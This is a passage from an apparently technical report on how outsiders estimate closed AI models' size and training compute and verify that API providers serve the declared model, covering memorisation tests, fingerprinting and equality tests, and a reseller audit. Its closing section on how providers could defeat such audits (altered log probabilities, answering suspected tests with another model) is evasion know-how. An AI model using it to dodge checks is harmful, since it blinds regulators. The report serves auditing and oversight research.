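| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 104 billion |
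| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion |

The figure of 405 billion appears more than once because it is the size of the largest dense model in the comparison. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash could be much larger.

Two models with the same minimum size can differ in true size by a factor of nine or more. MiMo-V2-Pro has a minimum of 111 billion parameters, but its true size is 1 trillion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also have a minimum of 111 billion, but this doesn't support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI has kept its models near a fixed size.

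A minimum can expose a declaration that understates a model's size, but not one that overstates it. If Anthropic declared that Sonnet 4.6 had 70 billion parameters, a minimum of 405 billion would be strong grounds for an inquiry. The same minimum would be consistent with a false declaration of 5 trillion.

Several methods now give compatible results for GPT-4o. Its score on Li's test corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with an interval from about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Erdil's estimate from speed and price, about 200 billion, falls within that interval and is above Nikolić's minimum. The agreement is reassuring but not very informative, because the interval is so wide.

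### Where the two methods disagree

| | Li | Nikolić |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must recall | Obscure facts | Famous texts |
| Main assumption | Training data cover obscure facts to a similar degree | All models saw the texts about equally often |
| Open models used for calibration | 93, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters | 19, from 8 to 405 billion parameters |
| Result for closed models | Estimate with a tenfold interval | Minimum only |
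| Refusals | Common, and lower the estimate | Possible if filters block literary texts |
| Reasoning before answering | Allowed | Must be off |

Both methods assume that the provider has not deliberately hidden what its model has memorised. Even without deliberate hiding, a model can look smaller or larger than it is.

Refusals are the largest source of accidental error in Li's test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Their overall scores of 72.6% and 51.1% correspond on Li's line to about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters, a 22-fold difference. Li thinks most of the gap comes from refusals and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as minimums. The low figure for Claude Opus 4.8 probably has the same cause. Penalising wrong answers would raise the estimates for cautious models but lower those for models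 that guess. With a penalty of two points, Claude Opus 4.7 rises from about 0.5 to 1.5 trillion, and GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

Models seem to refuse far less often when asked for the next word of *Hamlet* than when asked Li's hard questions. The clearest evidence comes from Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, two open models with 405 billion parameters that appear in both studies. Li estimated them at 22 and 58 billion because both declined most of the hard questions. Nikolić's held-out estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. His minimum for Claude Sonnet 4 is 405 billion, about eight times what Li estimated from the model's score without reasoning.

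For some OpenAI models, the disagreement is in the other direction. GPT-4.1 mini's score on Li's test corresponds to about 500 billion parameters, while Nikolić's minimum is 12 billion. Both could be right, but the minimum would then be only about 2% of the true size, well below the lowest share for any open model that Nikolić tested. GPT-4.1 mini almost never answers "I don't know", so lucky guesses may have raised its score on Li's test. It may also be unusually poor at reproducing literary texts for its size. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right without knowing the true size.

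Specialised training could affect either method. Nikolić restricts his to general-purpose models, because a model heavily retrained for programming may forget much of the literature it knew. Models don't always lose factual knowledge in this way. Li estimated that Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model with 1 trillion parameters, had 1.1 trillion. Developers could also unintentionally lower a model's score by filtering obscure web pages out of its training data. A service that searched the web before answering would raise the score. Li doubts that this happened in his tests, because no model answered more than about 28% of the tier 7 questions.

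Hidden reasoning is a growing problem for both methods. Li compared 30 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the score by only 2.3 points on average, but the individual effects ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, enough to lower a size estimate by a factor of 5 or raise it by a factor of 12. Nikolić requires reasoning to be off, since a model that can think first might work out the next word instead of remembering it. That rule excluded Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series, and it would now exclude GPT-6 Astra because customers can't switch off its reasoning.

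## Why size and ability do not give training compute

The legal thresholds depend on training compute, which an outsider can't work out from a model's size alone. The calculation also requires the amount of training data, which the model's answers don't directly reveal. It uses the number of active parameters, but memorisation tests estimate the total number. Ability isn't a reliable guide either, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same compute. Epoch AI labels its least certain estimates of closed models' training compute as accurate only to within a factor of about 30.

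### What the formula needs

The standard approximation for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a dense model this is the same as the European Commission's shortcut. It covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, add compute that the formula leaves out.

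An outsider can estimate N from speed and price, though only roughly. D is much harder, and knowing N hardly narrows it down, because developers have chosen very different amounts of data for models of a given size. These are open models whose developers published both numbers:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
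| GPT-3 (weights never published) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |

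Llama 3.1 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but took nearly as much compute to train, because Meta used over seven times as much text. The two models also get similar scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Developers sometimes train an existing model further. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on roughly another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The two models are the same size, but K2.5 took about twice as much compute in total. An outsider who assumed that a closed model used about 15 trillion tokens, because several recent models did, could therefore underestimate its training compute.

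### Total parameters and the EU threshold

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 1 trillion total parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token and learned from 15 trillion tokens. These numbers are close to Kimi K2's. The correct calculation uses the active parameters:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

With the total parameters, the result is about 31 times higher:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

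The first figure is less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the second is nine times the threshold.

Memorisation tests can easily lead to this mistake because recall follows the total parameter count more closely than the active one, as Li found. An accurate estimate from such a test would be close to 1 trillion parameters for this model, and anyone who put that number into the formula would wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

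Even an exact total parameter count would not show whether a model's training compute exceeded the threshold, because the share of parameters used for each token varies widely. It is about 3% in Kimi K2 and about 28% in Mixtral 8x7B. A model with 1 trillion parameters and Mixtral's share would use about 280 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

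### Better methods and better data

An outsider cannot reliably infer training compute from a model's ability either, because training methods improve quickly. A model as good as GPT-4 may have needed less compute than GPT-4 if it was trained later. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

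If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 23 over three years. At the ends of the interval, the factor is about 6 or about 150. An outsider who assumed that a new model took as much compute to train as an equally good model from three years earlier would therefore overestimate its training compute, and wouldn't know by how much.

Much of the improvement in training efficiency comes from data, which an outsider can't see in a model's design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

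If those two gains multiply, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 44-fold in six years, halving every 13 months. This is near the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues found. The two studies measured performance differently. Patel and Han's largest training runs also used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so their figures may not hold for leading models. Closed developers may also have better data than any that is publicly available.

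### Distillation and reinforcement learning

A developer can also transfer ability from a larger model to a smaller one through distillation, which can make the smaller model much better at a task with very little extra compute.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training the same open model, which has 32 billion parameters and comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 sample answers prepared with the much larger R1 model, it scored 72.6%. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, two passes over them would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the original model. An outsider judging by ability would have assumed that the version trained on R1's samples had used more training compute.

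Reinforcement learning takes substantial compute, but its effect on ability doesn't follow the relationship that holds for pretraining. For example, Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model, o3, were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, though Epoch AI's list gives o3 a slightly lower score of 147.

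A newer model can be better than an older one despite using less training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably achieved this with GPT-5 by doing more reinforcement learning and similar training on a smaller model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the compute figures.

A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it works on each question. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute per task than they ever did in training. Two tests of the same weights can therefore give very different scores, even though the training compute is identical.

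An outsider's estimate of a model's training compute would also depend on which measure of ability they used. When Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up, three of its four measures showed an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2 that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend.

### Attempts to convert ability into compute

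In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research suggests a rough rule that ten times more effective compute raises a model's ability by about one standard deviation of human performance. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware. The rule is based partly on exam results, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute. Redwood warns of "big error bars".

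The uncertainty grows when someone uses the rule in reverse. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 10 to 30, a lead of two standard deviations could mean 100 to 900 times more effective compute. That estimate also wouldn't separate added arithmetic from better methods, and only the arithmetic counts under the law.

Ability follows training compute more regularly among closely related models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied about 100 public models. Within a family such as Llama, ability rose predictably with the logarithm of training compute, but some families reached much higher ability than others with the same compute. To estimate a closed model's training compute from its ability, an outsider would need to know how efficient its training was, which developers usually keep secret.

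Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI models and their estimated training compute. It uses published details where it can, and for some closed models it has filled the gap with estimates from benchmark scores. Each entry has a label for how accurate Epoch AI thinks it is:

| Label | Approximate accuracy | What an estimate of 10^25 FLOP could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
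| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 30 | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

Even the best label allows much more error than the 30% margin that the EU allows providers. A speculative estimate would have to be above 3 × 10^26 FLOP to give good reason to think that a model exceeded the EU threshold. These estimates are useful for following trends across hundreds of models, where many of the errors cancel out, but they are weak evidence about any one company's declaration.

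### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 show how quickly any conversion from ability to compute can go out of date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a test text, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

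OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that they had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

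METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the losses of OpenAI's released models began falling much faster in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the change and by about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

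Ability did not track loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mostly through later training and reasoning. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147 in April 2025 to 155 in December and 159 in March 2026, by which time loss had begun to fall quickly. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in Epoch's index or its own to match the break in loss.

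From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models gained a lot of ability with almost no change in pretraining loss. A few months into 2026, that pattern no longer held. METR's researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, so progress in one can hide a change in the other.

The record doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used, either. The fall in loss could come from larger training runs, better methods or better data. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would have partly separated these causes. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused hardware available. This fits the timing, but it is an outsider's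 interpretation of public remarks.

The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When text is split into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so losses from different tokenizers are comparable only after a correction. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have made one. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. But the tokenizer change can't explain the drop in 2026, because OpenAI made the change two years earlier.

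Anthropic released its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test texts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

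Customers can't repeat these measurements because they would need log probabilities from the model before its later training, and companies rarely offer that version. A regulator could demand the loss figures, but to estimate compute from them it would also need the developer's internal data on how loss relates to compute.

### Auditing hidden reasoning tokens

Models also use compute each time they answer, and reasoning models generate many hidden tokens. The customer pays for these tokens but sees only the provider's count. At two operations per active parameter per token, 10,000 hidden tokens from a model with 32 billion active parameters take about 6.4 × 10^14 operations. If the provider reported 20,000 tokens instead, both the charge for them and the apparent compute would double.

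*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit by a trusted third party. The provider converts each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and combines the fingerprints in a hash tree, a structure in which changing any entry later also changes the code at the top. The auditor can then check the number of hidden tokens without reading the whole text. A second check tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the question and answer, in case the provider has padded it with meaningless tokens. In experiments, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

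PALACE, which many of the same researchers described in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), works without that cooperation. They argue that hashes offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole system that produces them. PALACE uses a trained model to predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and the visible answer, and it adjusts the prediction to the type of task because reasoning length varies a lot between subjects and styles of question. A model may also reason at very different lengths about the same question, so these predictions are better suited to detecting consistent overcharging than to proving that a single bill is wrong.

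## Checking that the model served is the model declared

To check whether a provider is serving the model it declared, a tester collects answers from the service and from a reference model (one whose identity the tester already trusts), then tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. This doesn't require estimating the model's size, design or training compute. It is an easier problem than estimating size, and the results are much better. On open models, several tests detect a complete swap nearly every time for less than a dollar in API charges.

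The tests are less reliable when a provider swaps the model for only some requests, or when an honest provider serves the right model in an unusual way. They also depend on a reference to compare against, which outsiders usually lack for a closed model.

How well such a test works depends on both its false-alarm rate (how often it flags an honest provider) and its power (how often it flags a dishonest one). Either number is a poor measure on its own, because a test that never flagged anyone would have a perfect false-alarm rate and no power.

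### Recognising a model by its answers

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B identified itself as DeepMind. The paper's tool, also called LLMmap, sends a model eight fixed questions and passes the answers to a classifier, a small neural network trained on labelled answers from 42 model versions. Those answers were collected under many combinations of temperature and system prompt (the hidden instructions that a provider or app developer puts before the user's text).

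The classifier named the right version 95.3% of the time with settings it had not seen in training. Its lowest accuracy was 84%, for Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with another company's fine-tuned version of the same model. This seriously limits its use for auditors, because a closely related model is a natural choice of substitute.

LLMmap did much worse in a later test with more realistic system prompts. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) used 18 prompts, most of them from working assistants for tasks such as coding and shopping. LLMmap picked the right model out of 27 only 36.6% of the time, and 57.4% of the time in an easier version with 12 candidates and more reference answers. The paper promotes a competing method, which scored 80.6% in the harder version, and it gave LLMmap far less varied reference answers than LLMmap's developers did. Still, the drop shows how much a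 long system prompt can disguise a model.

A classifier can recognise a model without reading its answers. Services usually send text in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own server for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. In a separate experiment, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

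The traffic pattern depends on more than the model's architecture. The classifier could almost always tell apart two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, because their later training made them write differently. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. A provider that changed its servers or software might change the fingerprint without changing the model. Traffic analysis is mainly a privacy risk, since it lets someone on the network learn which model another person is using, whereas an auditor with an account can read the answers directly.

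### Comparing two sets of answers

A classifier picks the known model that a service most resembles. An auditor who knows which model the provider declared can run a narrower test of whether the service's answers follow the same probabilities as the reference model's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the reference model several times each, then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test combines three averages:

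D = S_RR + S_SS − 2 × S_RS

S_RR is the average number of matches between two reference answers, S_SS the average between two answers from the service, and S_RS the average between a reference answer and a service answer. If the reference and the service run the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

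To judge whether 6 is large, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, repeating the split many times. The test flags the service if the real D is larger than 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to about 5% only if an honest service produces exactly the same distribution of answers as the reference.

Gao and colleagues tested this on quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4%. The test had much less power to tell 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones. It detected nearly all swaps between different models, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

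A test of 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024 found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been. These differences don't prove that the services were cheating, because quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the serving software could each produce one, and the test doesn't identify the cause.

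### Following one service over time

An auditor can also use a service's own earlier answers as the reference. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it works for closed models. An auditor who saved answers when the provider filed its documentation could repeat the prompts months later and test for a difference.

Log probabilities make this kind of monitoring more sensitive because each one is a precise number, while a single word of text reveals little about the probabilities behind it. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues proposed a method in which the auditor regularly requests the log probabilities of the first few candidate tokens for a fixed prompt. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the auditor compares averages and looks for a lasting shift. Most leading models no longer return log probabilities, so outsiders can now use this method mainly on open models and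 some older closed ones.

Both versions of the method detect only changes, so they would miss an undeclared model that the provider had served from the start. A detected change would not prove that the provider had swapped models, because it might have edited the system prompt or updated its software instead.

### False alarms from hidden instructions

Providers often add their own text to a customer's request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared token counts at 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. Some were adding hidden system prompts.

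Even tiny additions can mislead a test based on text. Wang and colleagues took five small open models, left the weights alone and added one of three system prompts: a single space, one short sentence, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They compared each result with the same model's answers without a system prompt, so every flag was a false alarm:

| Test | What it compares | False alarms in 15 trials |
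|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, position by position | 10 |
| RUT | How likely the reference model finds each answer, ranked against its own answers | 8 |
| LLMmap, adapted | Overall meaning and style of the text | 3 |
| AgentProv | Choice of tools | 1 |

The single space was enough for Model Equality Testing to flag three of the five models.

AgentProv, the researchers' own test, compares models by the tools they choose, not by the wording of their answers. Many models can call outside tools, such as a calendar or an email program. AgentProv offers a model several tools that do the same job, gives it a neutral request such as scheduling a meeting, and records which tool it picks. Different models tend to pick different tools, and these tendencies seem to come from training. The test repeats this 50 times for each of 20 situations, then adds up the squared differences between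 the service's choices and the reference model's. Like Model Equality Testing, it uses random shuffling to decide whether the total is too large to be chance.

AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never flagged a model compared with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine closed OpenAI models, with OpenAI's own API as the reference. In tests on OpenRouter, the same nine models all matched the official versions.

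Results on nine open-model services from other companies are harder to interpret, because nobody outside those companies knows what they were running. AgentProv accepted seven of the services, RUT two and Model Equality Testing one. Hidden system prompts probably explain some of the disagreement, since five of the services showed signs of having one. AgentProv may also have missed real changes, such as heavier quantization, that affect a model's wording but not its choice of tools.

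A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only part of its traffic, a case Cai and colleagues considered in 2025. AgentProv flagged a simulated service that answered 60% of requests with GPT-4o mini and the rest with GPT-4o, but did not flag it when the share of GPT-4o mini fell to 50%.

### API-TAIL and partial substitution

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to detect much smaller shares. Their test looks for a few odd answers among many normal ones, and is meant to allow for differences in how honest providers serve a model. The service only has to provide text, but the tester must also have the declared model's weights.

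The tester runs each answer through the declared model and measures how surprising the model finds it:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

For each token t, s_t is the surprise, or the token's negative log probability. H_t is the expected surprise at that point under the declared model, and σ_t² is the variance of the surprise. If the declared model produced the answer, z should usually be close to zero. A high z means the answer contains words the declared model would rarely have produced.

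An honest provider might use a higher temperature, which makes all its answers somewhat more surprising. The test corrects for this by finding the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to about zero. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

The researchers set the limit by running the declared model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, levels of precision, system prompts and repetition penalties. For each configuration, they found the number of answers scoring above 3 that an honest service would exceed in only 5% of audits. They used the highest of these numbers as the limit, which was between five and eight answers out of 200. If z followed a normal distribution, fewer than one answer in 200 would score above 3, so most of this allowance is for honest variation.

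The researchers tried the test on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using 26 services that appeared to be honest. They sent short requests with fixed settings and answers of at most 30 tokens, and ordinary requests with the provider's default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The researchers judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a brief check of whether each service obeyed the temperature setting, so they could not be certain that every service ran the declared weights.

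To measure power, they mixed real answers from cheaper or older models into answers from the declared one. These are the results when the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests:

| Declared model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
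| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

API-TAIL's statistical power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. Mei and colleagues adapted Model Equality Testing and RUT to the same conditions and tried them on short answers, with one substitute for each declared model, but neither detected any substitution. An audit with API-TAIL costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on one chip.

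The three weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the declared model. In one of those settings, API-TAIL never detected the substitution. Doubling the requests to 400 made no difference, and even when the old model answered a quarter of all requests, the power was only 7%. This case is realistic because a provider that has just launched a new model will still have the old one running.

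The same old model was much easier to detect in ordinary answers when another host served it. Mei and colleagues don't explain why, but the two hosts gave similar results with fixed settings, so the developer's default settings may have made the old model's answers look more typical of the new one. If so, the test's power depends on how a provider serves the substitute as well as on which substitute it picks.

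The low false-alarm rate also depends on which services are counted and on the researchers' knowledge of common practice. The 26 services exclude one that openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from their list of legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 26.9% on short answers. A regulator using such a test would need to know each provider's normal settings, or ask for them.

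### An audit of unofficial resellers

The most detailed evidence of substitution outside the laboratory comes from resellers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't sell access in every country, and many researchers find the official prices high. Unofficial services offer these users access to the same models without documenting where they get it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They could not establish who was legally responsible for 15 of the 17.

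They tested only three of the services in depth, from September to December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, giving 24 combinations of service and model. With the official APIs as the reference, LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 (46%) to a different model from the one advertised. It matched another three to the right model, but the match was unusually loose.

The 11 failures vary a lot in how suspicious they look:

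| Sold as | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

The substitutions in the first four rows would save a reseller money, and the one in the fifth might. But the four failures in the last three rows matched a newer or larger model from the same developer. A reseller has little reason to substitute such a model, and LLMmap is known to confuse closely related models, so some of these matches may be errors.

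Even the most striking result is uncertain. The two services whose GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 9 billion parameters should have scored much lower. The resellers may have sent different requests to different models, or they may have been running a model absent from LLMmap's list, where GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry. The match was looser than the official GPT-5's match with its own fingerprint.

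The researchers also tried both of their tests on six services that they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest:

| Test | Correct decisions | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 96% | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 88% | 5% | 19% |

A false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about one failure in 24, so false alarms at that rate can't explain 11. But the six services covered only three kinds of substitution, and real resellers may add system prompts that make errors more common. The audit is good evidence that these three resellers often failed to deliver what the official APIs deliver. It is weaker evidence about which models they used instead, and it provides no failure rate for the other 14 services.

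Services that passed the fingerprint test could still perform much worse than the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but there it answered only about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Such a change would matter to a regulator checking a safety claim, even if the weights were identical.

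### The need for a trusted reference

The audit of resellers was possible because the researchers could compare them with the official APIs. Outsiders testing the official API of a closed model have no such reference. They can't run API-TAIL, because only the developer has the weights. Model Equality Testing and AgentProv need answers from a trusted copy of the model, and LLMmap needs labelled examples. If those examples came from the official API, the test would only compare the API with itself.

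| Reference | What a match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights that the tester runs | The host serves the open model it advertises | Small changes that the test can't detect |
| The developer's official API | A reseller passes on the developer's model | Whether the official API serves the declared model |
| The same service at an earlier date | The model has not noticeably changed | Whether it was the declared model to begin with |
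| A copy that a regulator has obtained from the developer | The public gets the model that the regulator has | Whether the developer described that model truthfully |

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* doesn't give regulators a reference independent of the public API, because it requires only a web address for a model offered through a service. To get such a reference, a regulator would have to obtain the weights or supervised access to a server running them.

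Even then, the tests would check only whether the public is served the same model the regulator was given. Suppose a provider declares a model with 1 trillion parameters, but gives the regulator a copy of a model with 500 billion and serves that smaller model to the public. Every test would correctly show a match, as would a cryptographic proof that the service used those weights. The regulator would have to open the copy and count its parameters to discover the false declaration, and even that would not reveal the training compute.

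## How a provider could defeat these checks

Researchers tested most of these methods on models whose providers were not trying to hide anything. A provider trying to mislead a regulator could withhold data, delay its responses, train its model to refuse certain questions, or answer suspected tests with a different model. Some of these steps are easy, and companies already take many of them for ordinary commercial reasons, so a distorted measurement is weak evidence of bad intent. Answering tests with a different model is the hardest tactic to counter, because the tester receives that model's real answers at its normal speed. Researchers have tested a few countermeasures, mostly against simulated evasion.

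A provider could make a model look smaller than it is to support a false declaration, or sell a small model under the name of a large one to save money. A step that helps with one of these deceptions usually hinders the other.

### Withheld and noisy probabilities

The simplest countermeasure is to stop returning log probabilities, as most leading providers have done. None of the published methods can measure a model's width without them. Customers also lose a way to judge the model's confidence in each word.

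A provider can also make these checks harder by returning only the log probability of the chosen token. NightVision can still estimate width from this, but it needs far more tokens than the 2024 method. Ellis and colleagues suggest that a more efficient method may exist, so this protection could weaken.

A provider could also keep the feature but alter the probabilities it returns. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that this could make a model look wider than it is. Larger changes would hide more but make the probabilities less useful to customers.

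Small errors in the log probabilities would not prove that a provider had altered them. Models commonly run in a number format with about three significant decimal digits, which adds rounding errors to every value. The values also vary slightly between identical requests.

### Delayed and smoothed responses

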